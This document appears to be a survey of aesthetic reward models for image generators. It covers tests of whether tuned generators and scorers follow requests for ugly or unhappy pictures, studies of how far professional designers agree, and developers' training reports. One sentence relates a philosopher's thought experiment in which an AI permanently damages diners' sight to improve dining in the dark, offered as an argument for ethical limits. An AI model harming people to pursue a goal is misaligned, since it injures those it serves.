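DanceFlux had the worst result by far. Its pictures for ugly prompts averaged 12.78, higher than Nano Banana's 12.1 for ordinary captions. Its training reward included CLIP, which is good at recognizing requests for ugly images, as the next table shows, but that evidently wasn't enough to offset the influence of HPSv2.1.

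Guo and colleagues compared the three aesthetics-tuned generators with their counterparts, prompt by prompt. All three tuned versions had higher HPSv3 scores, with p-values below $10^{-10}$ on a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired scores. DanceFlux and Playground matched the request clearly less often than their counterparts, but the PickScore version did not (p = 0.57 on McNemar's test, which uses only prompts on which one generator succeeded and the other failed). Since training on PickScore made the pictures more conventional without this loss, a higher aesthetic score is not enough to establish that a generator ignored its prompt.

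FLUX.1 Krea is also tuned to a preference, yet it did best in its family. The team suggests that it stayed flexible because it was built from a raw version of FLUX instead of FLUX.1-dev, or because its tuning was lighter and more particular. Testing the raw version would help separate these explanations.

In a further experiment, DanceFlux and Krea started from images that Nano Banana had already made ugly, with the same prompt. Both generators made the images less ugly. The HPSv3 score rose by 3.13 points with DanceFlux and 2.18 with Krea.

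### How the scorers ranked the pairs

Guo and colleagues then gave each scorer the anti-aesthetic prompt with both pictures and counted how often the picture that Qwen had rated the better match got the higher score.

| Scorer | Correct |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
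| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which were trained only to match images with text, did best, so the prompts were not too complicated for small models. The other models probably did worse because they were trained on human preferences. HPSv3 did worst, even though it is built on a much larger vision-language model. Its raters were told to consider more than how well an image matched the text, which may have contributed.

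The paper's general verdict that reward models do very poorly fits HPSv3 and HPSv2.1 but not PickScore, which did as well as GPT-5-Chat. The requested picture was also the right answer in nearly every pair, so a scorer that always favoured blur would have done very well. Guo and colleagues scored each picture with both prompts, which would allow a better measure:

$$D=\big[s(I_a,p_a)-s(I_o,p_a)\big]-\big[s(I_a,p_o)-s(I_o,p_o)\big]$$

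Here $I_a$ and $I_o$ are the anti-aesthetic and ordinary pictures, and $p_a$ and $p_o$ are their prompts. If $D$ is positive, changing the prompt moves the scores in the right direction, even if general appeal still determines the ranking. If $D$ is near zero, changing the prompt has little or no effect on the comparison.

In one published pair, HPSv3 scored the ordinary picture 11.56 and the requested one 0.17, both under the anti-aesthetic prompt. By the plain Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 11.39 means that only about one person in 88,000 would choose the requested picture, though HPSv3's full formula allows for uncertainty and is less extreme. Suppose a generator produces the requested kind of picture 99 times in 100 and the ordinary kind once. After ideal tuning with $\beta=1$, it would produce the requested kind about once in 900 attempts. With $\beta=10$, it would still do so 97%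 of the time, so even a gap this large has little effect if the KL penalty is strong enough.

### Sad, angry and frightened faces

The emotion test avoids blur and distortion. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people with Nano Banana, then used it to edit them into sad, angry and frightened versions. They scored both the happy and unhappy pictures against a prompt for the negative emotion.

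| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy picture higher than the angry one 81% of the time. In a conference poster, Guo and colleagues show one face that scored 14.60 when happy, 12.80 when sad, 11.40 when angry and 10.60 when afraid.

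This test is closer to a controlled edit than the main test is, but the happy picture is always the original and the others are edited. If editing leaves faint traces, a scorer that penalizes those traces will appear to penalize sadness. Starting from sad faces and editing them into happy ones would rule this out.

DanceFlux also tended to draw neutral or happy faces when asked for unhappy ones. BLIP scored the match with "angry" at 0.27 for DanceFlux and 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev.

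The team then tested prompts for social criticism, such as an anti-war picture, and reports that DanceFlux's pictures came out clean and sometimes warm. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture above Krea's in all 20 pairs. This is weak evidence of a bias against criticism, because DanceFlux was trained on HPSv3's predecessor and would probably win with most prompts. The team chose not to measure how critical the pictures are, arguing that no objective measure exists, and published them for readers to judge.

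### The Scream and other artworks

HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. Ordinary pictures generated by Nano Banana averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the two paintings scored 2.3 and 3.5 standard deviations below that average, respectively. Three less famous paintings from LAPIS, a collection of rated artworks, scored below zero, the lowest at −4.28. Each painting's prompt was a factual description written by Qwen, and the Matisse prompt named the painting's style.

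HPSv3 seems to give low scores to paintings in general, or to photographs of them, with their cracks, faded pigment and uneven light. About 10,000 LAPIS paintings of many styles averaged 5.86, only 0.63 above *The Scream*, and the model's best training examples were photographs. The scores therefore don't show that HPSv3 penalizes Munch for his anguish. The low scores that LAION's predictor gave abstract art are better evidence that a model favors some kinds of painting over others, because the comparison was with other paintings.

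Guo and colleagues expected this objection and answer that generators can now imitate such styles, that failing to recognize important art is itself a bias, and that a generator trained on the score will avoid these styles whatever the reason for their low scores. The last point is the most convincing, though it assumes that a generated picture in Munch's style scores as badly as a photograph of his painting, which would be easy to check.

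The team also used 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or similar effects. When prompts asked for those effects, HPSv3 scored clean generated pictures 5.90 points higher on average than the photographs. Because photographers chose the effects, this test is better evidence about art than the 300 captions, although it still compares real photographs with generated pictures.

### Artistic intent or technical damage?

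The prompts come from descriptions of bad pictures, and many of them read like lists of faults. Examples on the website for *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* include a surfer against "a flat, hideous gray void of low-quality digital artifacts" and a train whose warped wheels make "realism impossible even when scaled down". An artist might want a melted train but would be unlikely to ask for it in those words. Ugliness in art also usually works because there is a reason for that picture to be ugly in that way, and randomly combined defects lack such a reason.

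A test that prompts for unconventional or ugly images measures whether a generator follows unusual instructions, which is useful to people other than artists. For example, someone training a program to repair old photographs needs pictures of damaged ones.

The smaller judge has a related limitation because it learned from VisionReward's labels and the prompts came from VisionReward's guidelines. It can detect the features that VisionReward's annotators called bad, but not whether a picture succeeds as art. The larger judge also wrote the prompts, so it may be unusually good at matching pictures to its own wording. Having artists write the prompts and choose between the results would avoid all three problems.

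### The argument against a universal taste

Guo and colleagues accept that a population has an average preference, but only as a statistic. They object to training on it, first because even a well-meaning developer's idea of a good picture reflects the developer's background and the people who rated the training pictures. Earlier work on this kind of bias mostly concerned race and gender, and Guo and colleagues extend it to lighting, colour and style.

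Even if the average preference were right for most users, it would be the wrong guide for someone who has asked for something else. The paper compares this to a machine that sorts pineapples by the most popular flavour and throws out the sour one a customer ordered.

Guo and colleagues argue that if every picture is polished, pictures no longer reflect reality or what the user asked for. Constantly happy pictures also add to "toxic positivity", the pressure to treat sadness, anger and fear as faults, although these feelings help people notice danger and sympathize with others. The team also predicts a feedback loop in which users get used to the glossy style and vote for it, and their votes train the next generator to be glossier.

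The pineapple argument rests only on the premise that a tool should do what its user clearly asks, so it doesn't require a theory of art or an experiment. These tests don't provide the evidence needed to support the claims about society. Researchers could look for the feedback loop by recording which pictures people choose before and after several weeks of using a generator that makes glossy images.

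### Helliwell's case for some misalignment

People who worry that a future superintelligent AI might not share human values usually have moral values in mind. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Helliwell (2024) argues that the problem also covers aesthetic values, but that fully aligning AI with them would be a mistake. This supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate view that AI should align with some human values but not all.

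People are sometimes wrong about what is good, and art offers many examples. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell agrees with the hosts that a system that always gave people what they think they want could deprive them of the next Van Gogh. She adds that AI may use different features than people do. Some image-recognition systems rely more on texture than on shape, so a system might infer from our love of landscapes that we like green.

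Such differences could produce something new. Her example is the weirdness of AI pictures with extra fingers or misplaced features, which some artists seek out because no person would make those mistakes. Helliwell makes this weirdness central to *The Aesthetics of AI Art*.

She also uses a thought experiment to argue that some creative ideas must be ruled out on ethical grounds. In it, an AI learns that people enjoy dining in the dark and decides to improve the experience by permanently damaging their sight.

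Like Guo and colleagues, Helliwell opposes training on average taste. A generator that makes a blurred cat for everyone who asks for one would satisfy Guo and colleagues, but it would not give Helliwell the art she hopes for, which nobody yet knows how to request.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the historical argument to aesthetic scores. It argues that a scorer trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have rated Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. The paper concedes that contemporaries largely welcomed the Renaissance. A bigger difficulty is that most rejected art was never rediscovered, so a low score doesn't indicate hidden merit, and developers can't find another *Olympia* by rewarding low scores.

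### The case for a conventional default

Most prompts leave many details unspecified. If 95% of people who type "a cat in a window" want a sharp, well-lit picture, a conventional result is the best guess. Users with unusual taste can add a few words to get something else. Without a conventional default, everyone else would have to ask for good lighting every time.

People who use unflattering words in a prompt may still want a good-looking image. A person who asks for a messy kitchen probably wants a well-composed picture of one, and "dark" may mean a moody scene with the subject still visible. A generator that produced bad photography in response to every such word would disappoint many people.

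This justifies a default for whatever the prompt doesn't specify, but it doesn't justify overriding a prompt that explicitly asks for heavy blur. Nano Banana's 99% success rate shows that a widely used generator can follow such prompts.

### Giving the prompt priority

Guo and colleagues had some success with negative guidance, which doesn't require retraining the main model. The user also lists what to avoid, such as "sharp focus, high quality", and the program steers away from it at each generation step. The results were sometimes better than Nano Banana's, but the method needs careful tuning for each picture.

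Several developers in 2026 reward an image's match to the prompt separately from its general appeal. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes an aesthetic reward and a separate alignment reward, which excludes beauty and caps the score of any image that fails the most important criteria. *WeLM-Image* also uses separate rewards, and its alignment reward checks a list of criteria that includes negation and style.

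*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines preference models with one score for requested content and another that penalizes unwanted additions. One of the preference models was trained on about 5 million Arena votes, with random changes to the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, and with added noise. This should make the model less likely to give an image a low score for being dark or grainy, but also less able to give it a higher score when the user asked for that look.

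Using separate rewards for alignment and aesthetics makes the trade-off between them visible but doesn't remove it. Suppose an ugly picture that follows the prompt gets 0.9 for alignment and 0.2 for aesthetics, while a pretty one that ignores the prompt gets 0.3 and 0.9. If the developer adds the two rewards, the pretty picture scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. Doubling the weight of alignment reverses the result, and so does switching off the aesthetic reward for prompts that ask for an unpolished picture.

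Guo and colleagues would let users set the weight of the general preference. This is simple with best-of-n selection, because the program can change the weight for each request. Fine-tuning builds one weight into the generator, so a developer would have to train several versions or teach the generator to take the weight as an extra input.

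## Professional artists, designers and general users as raters

A score for general appeal comes from the judgments of particular people. The best-known scorers were trained on judgments from contest photographers, AI enthusiasts, users of a web app and paid annotators. Apart from ArtMuse and Baidu's scorer, professionals have had a smaller part, such as setting the test that HPSv3's raters had to pass. Professionals look at pictures more closely than most people do, so their judgments could be better training data. But most users of image generators are not artists, and a score that reflects professional taste might serve them worse.

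### Ten designers and nine criteria

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers rank AI-made logos, posters, flyers, cards, presentations and social-media graphics. The designers had 4 to 10 years of experience, lived in eight countries and earned about $90 an hour. FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite each made one picture per prompt, and the designers did not know which generator had made which picture.

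Every prompt began with the purpose and audience of the design. For five designers it then described the style, and for the other five it described the layout and contents. The style group judged overall preference, mood, colour harmony, typographic craft and visual hierarchy, which is how clearly a design guides the eye from the most important element to the least. The layout group judged overall preference and whether the colours, positions and text were as requested. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. The criteria came from pilot interviews with designers, and the planning also drew on the Human Creativity Benchmark, earlier research by Contra Labs.

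The designers ranked each set of four pictures by comparing them two at a time. Each set makes six pairs, so the dataset's 3,600 rankings contain 21,600 choices. No ranking contains a contradiction, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which is surprising for so many close judgments. The program may have inferred some choices from earlier ones, in which case the designers made fewer than 21,600 separate judgments.

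The researchers work for Lica World, which also published the prompts, and for Contra, a network where freelance designers find clients. Both companies could benefit if developers decide they need designers' judgments. The data and code are public, so others can check the results.

### How far the designers agreed

Kendall's τ compares two people's rankings of the same four pictures:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

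$C$ is the number of pairs that both people put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. If they agree on five of the six pairs, τ is 4/6, or 0.67. Random rankings give a τ of 0 on average. The share of pairs on which they agree is $(1+\tau)/2$.

The majority share is the percentage of the five votes won by the preferred picture in a pair, which can be 60%, 80% or 100%. A preference cycle occurs when the group's majorities contradict one another, as in the earlier example of three raters who rank three pictures ABC, BCA and CAB.

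Zhu and colleagues calculated the same figures for groups of five people who had ranked types of sushi, rated films or ranked pictures in HPDv2's test set. For HPDv2 they used only the four best generators.

| What people ranked | τ | Two people agree | Majority share | Sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as requested | 0.22 | 61% | 77% | 6% |
| Positions as requested | 0.18 | 59% | 75% | 15% |
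| Overall preference, layout group | 0.16 | 58% | 75% | 15% |
| Overall preference, style group | 0.16 | 58% | 74% | 15% |
| Mood and tone | 0.15 | 57% | 74% | 13% |
| Colours as requested | 0.14 | 57% | 74% | 11% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.13 | 56% | 73% | 9% |
| Typographic craft | 0.12 | 56% | 73% | 8% |
| Colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% | 72% | 14% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 57% | 74% | 11% |
| Films | 0.22 | 61% | 76% | 15% |
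| HPDv2 pictures | 0.30 | 65% | 79% | 6% |
| Random choices | 0 | 50% | 69% | 21% |

The designers agreed only slightly more than chance on every criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, in how much people agree, graphic design is closer to food and films than to ordinary picture quality. But the pictures may explain part of the difference in agreement between TASTE and HPDv2. TASTE's four generators, released between December 2025 and February 2026, may be closer to one another in quality than HPDv2's, which date from 2023 or earlier.

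The designers agreed most on whether the text was correct, which a general user or the text-recognition program that *Mage-Flow* uses in training could also judge. They agreed least on visual hierarchy, typographic craft and colour harmony, where expertise should matter more.

Weak agreement doesn't make expert judgment useless, because averaging more opinions removes some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average votes of two separate panels of $n$ people would correlate:

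$$\text{reliability}=\frac{n\tau}{1+(n-1)\tau}$$

Two panels of five designers would correlate at only 0.36 on colour harmony and 0.59 on accuracy of text. Reaching 0.8 would take about 35 designers per panel for colour harmony and about 14 for accuracy of text.

The designers disagreed even about faults such as content that the prompt had not asked for. The share of pictures they marked as having a major fault of this kind ranged from 3% to 26%, depending on the designer.

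### Did the designers have opposing tastes?

On all nine criteria, the designers' choices contained fewer cycles than random choices would. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the designers shared a weak common taste, with individual noise, rather than splitting into camps with opposing tastes. If so, training a single score would be the right approach.

The argument doesn't work for every kind of camp. Suppose three of the five designers always prefer sparse layouts and the other two always prefer crowded ones. Three equal camps whose rankings rotate would produce cycles, but here the same three designers win every vote, so the majorities never form one. A single score would still overrule the other two every time.

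In each group, one designer stood out for disagreeing with the others. For all five criteria in the style group, the pair that agreed least included that group's outlier. The same was true of the layout group's outlier for three of four criteria. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers less weight or having someone repeat the work, which makes sense if the designers were careless. But if they have a consistent but unusual taste, giving them less weight would underrepresent that taste in the data. Asking them to judge some pairs a second time would help show whether they were careless or consistent.

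### How well scorers predict designers' choices

Zhu and colleagues then tested how often existing scorers chose the image that most of the five designers preferred. They also trained small networks on the designers' choices, using image and text embeddings from a frozen vision-language model. The last row of the table is calculated from their published vote counts.

| Scorer | Agreement with the designers' majority |
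|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | 49.9% |
| PickScore | 52.2% |
| Six open vision-language models | 50.9% to 53.9% |
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% |
| Trained on TASTE, scoring each picture separately | 58.3% |
| Trained on TASTE, comparing both pictures at once | 61.1% |
| Another designer, estimated | about 60% |

None of the existing scorers reached 55%. LAION's predictor did worst on accuracy of text, where it chose the designers' preferred picture only 41% of the time, which is unsurprising because it never receives the prompt. HPSv2.1 did best on mood, at 59%. HPSv2.1 and PickScore were at a disadvantage because they received only the design's purpose, not the description of style or layout that the designers read. The test did not include HPSv3.

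The vision-language models received the full text but often chose by position. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two pictures, the models picked the same side as before for 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. On the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues give 74.1% as the ceiling for a single designer, which would leave their best model 13 points short. But that number is the average majority share, and each designer's own vote helps to decide the majority. Five people choosing at random would score 69% on it. (The paper gives 62.5% for random choices, which is actually the chance of a 3–2 split.)

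A fairer test compares each designer with the other four. The designers voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 5–0 vote, everyone agrees with the rest, and in a 4–1 vote, four out of five do. In a 3–2 vote, each of the three winners faces a 2–2 tie among the others, which counts as half, and the two losers are outvoted. The average is

$$1\times0.173+0.8\times0.361+0.3\times0.466\approx0.60$$

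So the best trained model predicts the majority about as well as another designer would, and HPSv2.1 is about 6 points behind.

The 61.1% figure may be slightly high, because Zhu and colleagues used the same measure to pick the best of several versions. With only four generators in the data, the model may also have learned to recognize the generator that designers liked best, rather than what makes a design good. Testing it on pictures from a fifth generator would settle this. The best version can only compare two pictures, so a developer who needs a score for a single picture would have to use the version that reached 58.3%.

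### Twenty designers and 600 app screens

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 designers with at least a year of professional experience choose one screen from each of the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the screens as web code, so they did not come from image generators.

On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. For choices between two options, alpha is on nearly the same scale as τ, so these 20 designers agreed slightly more than TASTE's did on any criterion. By the formula above, the average of 20 such designers' choices has a reliability of 0.87, which makes it a much more dependable target than the average of five. The designers spent only about nine seconds on each pair and might have agreed more if they had taken longer.

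Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and ranged from 54% to 57% for login, camera and media-player screens. A form has a clear purpose, and its layout either helps or hinders people filling it in, while the other screens leave more room for style.

The designers also had to say whether the better screen was slightly or much better. One designer chose "much better" for 94% of pairs, and another almost never chose it. Their judgments of which screen was better are therefore easier to combine than their ratings of how much better it was.

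Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the panel almost evenly, and GPT-5 grouped their reasons. The designers disagreed about whether a screen should be calm with few options or show more information in one view, whether it should emphasize one action or offer many, and about decorative images. Some found light colours trustworthy, while others found dark ones premium. These differences of opinion are reasonable, and a longer list of criteria would not remove them because both sides were often applying the same criterion.

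It is less clear how stable each designer's taste is. Peng and colleagues noticed that designers sometimes changed their answers while deciding, but did not measure how often a designer would choose differently on another day. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted those choices slightly better than a model trained on everyone's (60.2% against 57.5%), which gives some support for personalized scorers.

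### Award-winning designs and a model judge

Design awards provide another kind of expert judgment, because a jury has already selected the winners. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 short briefs based on award-winning works: 100 posters from the competition 100 Beste Plakate and 303 works of many kinds from the ADC Annual Awards. Six generators each made a design for every brief. A language model, gpt-6.1-sol, rather than human designers, then scored the winners and the generated designs on five qualities, without being told which was which.

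The generator ArtArk had a slightly higher average than the award winners, with 79.6 against 78.3 for posters and 80.7 against 80.3 for the other works. The other five generators scored below the winners. All six scored lower than the winners on originality, by 6 to 16 points for posters and 4 to 15 for the other works.

The result for ArtArk needs independent confirmation, because the study's code is on a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI. ArtArk leads when originality counts for 30% of the total, but it would fall behind if originality counted for more than about 43% for posters or 36% for the other works. The comparison may also be unfair to the winners, because the judge received only the first picture on each award page, which could be a detail or a film still.

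We learn more from the study about the judge than about designers' taste. The judge scored all six generators above the winning posters for visual organization. Perhaps many of the winners have weak layouts. But juries may also choose posters for breaking the usual layout rules, and the judge may have marked them down for it despite instructions to allow for unconventional work. Having designers rate the same pictures without knowing their origin would test both this result and the one on originality.

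### Liking, judging quality and detecting AI

Artists might prefer different pictures than other people do, judge quality more precisely, or be better at recognizing AI-made pictures. A difference in one of these doesn't imply a difference in the others.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople with similar education could prompt Stable Diffusion XL Turbo. The artists had worked in visual art for 22 years on average. One task was to copy a reference picture, and the other was to make a picture as different from it as possible. The artists did slightly better at both.

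The generator made four pictures for each prompt, and participants picked the one that best suited the task. Eisenmann and colleagues found no difference between the groups (p = 0.71), but the test measured judgment rather than liking, and it was not very sensitive. The "best" picture was the one whose CLIP embedding was closest to the reference, or furthest from it in the second task, so an artist got no credit for noticing something that CLIP misses. The four pictures were also so similar, with an average CLIP similarity above 0.9, that there was little to choose between them, as the researchers acknowledge.

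Artists seem to be better than crowdworkers at detecting AI-made pictures. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti et al., 2024) tested 177 crowdworkers, about 3,800 professional artists and 13 artists with experience of identifying AI images. The crowdworkers generally could not tell AI-made pictures from human art. The professionals did much better, and the 13 specialists better still, though the specialists often mistook errors by less skilled human artists for signs of AI. The generators tested are now old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

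*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) connects detection of AI images with liking, using a 2024 online test of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. They judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. Self-described art experts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for people who knew almost nothing about art.

People were also more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. The difference was 22.1 percentage points overall and 22.8 for self-described experts, after adjusting for how each person and each picture scored in general. The experts were better at the test, but they linked liking with human authorship as strongly as everyone else did. It is unclear which came first, since people may like a picture more because they believe a human made it. The participants were also readers of one blog,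 who are not typical users.

Artists who recognize AI-made pictures might mark them down for their origin, which matters mainly in datasets that mix generated pictures with human work. In TASTE, the designers knew that every picture was AI-made, so a dislike of AI art could not favour one picture over another.

None of these studies asked both professionals and general users which of the same generated pictures they preferred. The blog's public data could allow a similar comparison because they include each person's favourite picture and familiarity with art. A researcher could check whether the 379 self-described experts chose different AI-made pictures from everyone else.

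### Can experts judge on behalf of users?

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PrefGen*, used both kinds of rater to test a method that adapts an image generator to one person's taste, using a few pictures that the person liked and disliked. Fifteen people with experience in visual design saw such a set of pictures and chose which of two new pictures suited that person better. They chose PrefGen's picture more than 63% of the time against each of six other methods. Fifty participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific chose it more often, from 79% to 97% of the time.

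Mo and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers respond quickly to obvious features such as colour and style. They did not test this, and the paper does not specify the question the crowdworkers answered. The wording of a question can change how people rank pictures, as it did in the study of attractive faces, so the larger margins may not be due to the raters' lack of expertise.

In another test, ten experts saw pictures that a real Pick-a-Pic user had liked and disliked, then guessed which of two other pictures the user had preferred. They were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For simulated users, whose likes and dislikes came from a fixed list of attributes, they were right 98.7% of the time. The experts could evidently recognize a consistent style, but real users' choices follow such a style much less closely. Mo and colleagues did not give the same test to general users,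 who might have done no better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about having professionals choose on users' behalf.

### Choosing between experts and users

Professionals can often explain what is wrong with a picture. A user may dislike a poster without knowing that cramped lettering is the reason. Separate scores from designers for lettering, layout and colour can identify the cause. These scores also let a developer give lettering more weight for posters than for landscapes. If the product is a tool for designers, then designers are also its users.

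For a general image generator, users have a better claim than designers to decide what is appealing, because the pictures are for them. If most people like a strongly coloured landscape, they aren't wrong just because designers find it vulgar. But users' quick choices may also reward things they would not want on reflection, such as a prettier face instead of a sharper picture. None of the studies of designers tested whether professionals avoid this.

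Designers could therefore identify faults and judge whether a layout does what the client asked, while users' choices determine general appeal. This would keep a designer's dislike of a colour scheme separate from a finding that the text is illegible, though it would not remove disagreement.

Cost also favours this division. TASTE used about 145 hours of designers' time, which cost roughly $13,000, or 60 cents per choice. At that rate, one professional opinion on each of HPDv3's 1.17 million comparisons would cost about $700,000, and a reliable judgment of colour harmony would need dozens of opinions per pair. Small sets of expert judgments are affordable, and TASTE's 720 prompts were enough to train a model that predicted the panel's choices about as well as another designer would, at least for the four generators in its training data.

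## What developers of released image generators report

In 2023, Meta tuned an image generator on pictures that a few specialists had picked by hand. Developers have since trained scorers on millions of public votes, and at least one company has gone back to relying on the taste of a small team. Their papers and posts describe training on a scale few academic experiments reach, but most of the authors also have a product to promote.

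### Two thousand photographs

*Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta reduced a pool of billions of images to 2,000. Meta used an aesthetic score only in the coarse first stage, along with other automatic filters such as the number of likes. This stage left 200,000 images. Trained annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000.

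The specialists looked for balanced composition, light from an angle and an uncluttered background. They preferred vibrant colours with strong contrast and avoided monochrome pictures. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria are subjective and depend on culture.

The generator had been pretrained on 1.1 billion images. The team then fine-tuned it on the 2,000 images for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images each, or up to 480 passes through the set. They stopped while the training loss was still falling, because longer training would have reduced the range of things the generator could depict.

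Five raters compared each pair of images from the tuned and untuned versions, and found the tuned one more appealing in 82.9% of cases on a standard set of prompts and 91.2% on prompts based on what users ask for. These raters did not see the prompts, so they could not penalize an appealing image for failing to match its prompt. Other raters saw the prompts and also preferred the tuned version for faithfulness, but much less often (36.7% and 47.9%, with ties allowed).

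The chosen photographs may not account for all of the improvement. During tuning, Dai and colleagues also raised the noise offset, which helps a generator produce strong contrast, from 0.02 to 0.1. Tuning on 2,000 ordinary pictures with the same noise offset would separate the two effects.

*Playground v2.5* (2024) describes three aims: better colour and contrast, good results across different aspect ratios, and a closer match with human preferences, especially for fine details of people. Its developers left better prompt alignment for future work. Guo and colleagues later found that the model followed requests for ugly pictures less often than Stable Diffusion XL did.

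Both teams wanted strong colour, so strong colour in a tuned generator's images may come from a developer's choice rather than an error in a scorer.

### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

By 2025 users were complaining about such polished pictures. Krea, a company that makes creative tools, and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, released FLUX.1 Krea on July 31 of that year. In its announcement, Krea (2025) blamed the "AI look" partly on developers' pursuit of benchmarks for things like correct text and object counts. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the announcement, lists the look's signs as overly smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, bland compositions and oversaturated or uniformly bright pictures.

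Krea also blamed the scorers, naming PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and LAION's predictor. It objected that many such models are versions of CLIP that work at 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 picture to that size leaves about one pixel for every 21, so pores and fine hairs largely disappear and the scorer has little basis for telling waxy skin from real skin.

In a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea described LAION's predictor as strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. The independent evidence supports only part of this. Taylor and colleagues' audit, *The Algorithmic Gaze*, found that captions mentioning women were over-represented among high-scoring images. But in Xu's controlled edits, softening photographs of faces lowered their scores. Perhaps the predictor gives higher scores to portraits with a sharp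 face and a blurred background, which would fit both findings. Blurring only the background of the same portraits would test this.

Krea's objection to averaging preferences would apply even to a better scorer. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, Krea argued, a model trained on both people's choices ends up with a compromise that pleases neither. Krea accepted large, varied datasets for anatomy, text and prompt following, where there is a correct answer, but not for aesthetics.

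The Bradley–Terry formula supports this when tastes are evenly split. Both styles get the same score, so training rewards only qualities both groups like, such as clean detail. If the split is uneven, strong training makes nearly all the output follow the majority's style, as in the earlier example of styles A and B.

*BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model*, a summary of the announcement, describes how Krea deliberately trained its model toward one taste. Krea started from a raw version of FLUX that Black Forest Labs had not yet tuned for looks, because most open models already had too fixed a style. It trained this version on hand-picked pictures and on output from its own earlier model. It then ran several rounds of preference training on choices by annotators who knew the model's weaknesses and followed a clear artistic direction. The process needed fewer than a million examples.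 Krea had also tried public preference datasets, but they led to unexpected behaviour.

This makes the choice of taste explicit, and users who dislike it can pick a different model. But it doesn't help someone who loves minimalist drawings unless another developer builds a model for that taste.

According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, people preferred the model to earlier open ones and rated it about equal to the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. The announcement gives no figures, and Black Forest Labs had an interest in the result. If the claim is right, a model built on one team's taste also did well with other people. In *Position*, Guo and colleagues found that the model followed requests for ugly pictures more often than FLUX.1-dev did, which is better evidence than the ratings that the model avoids a polished default.

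The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* informally compares Krea's image generator with OpenAI's. Vague prompts mostly revealed differences in content, so both generators received detailed descriptions of three photographs, written by a language model. The post calls OpenAI's picture of a cat more correct and Krea's more attractive. It criticizes the heavy background blur in OpenAI's portrait as part of the AI look, but the blur followed the prompt, which asked for "shallow depth of field creating a soft bokeh effect".

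### What Krea disclosed about its next model

Krea released Krea 2 on June 22, 2026 (Krea, 2026). *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes in unusual detail where aesthetic judgments influence training.

Some developers object to filtering by aesthetic score because it may remove photographs with intentional blur. They still use these scores in the later stages of pretraining, but only to remove extremely poor images, not to train more heavily on high-scoring ones. They also remove AI-generated images in these stages because even a small share biases the model's output.

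A small hand-picked set comes next. Lee and colleagues found it especially useful for correcting high saturation and bad textures in earlier versions of the model. Those versions had not yet gone through any preference training, so something else had caused the high saturation, although the experiments with HPSv2 suggest that optimizing a preference score can also make colours too strong.

Krea then trains on pairs of pictures, first synthetic pairs and then pairs judged by in-house annotators who know the model's quirks. Ordinary direct preference optimization made both the preferred and the rejected pictures less likely, at different rates, and fine-grained artifacts appeared late in training. The method's loss allows both likelihoods to fall, so Krea changed the loss to limit the decline.

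Krea's last training stage is group-relative reinforcement learning with four rewards, for aesthetics, prompt following, text and artifacts. The aesthetic reward is a Bradley–Terry model and accounts for most of the change. Krea also tried a vision-language model that compares two pictures directly, but scoring pictures one at a time took less compute and avoided position bias. With only the aesthetic and prompt-following rewards, the generator made pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General vision-language models often missed these faults, so Krea trained a separate model to detect them. Hong and colleagues had found a similar problem in a smaller experiment.

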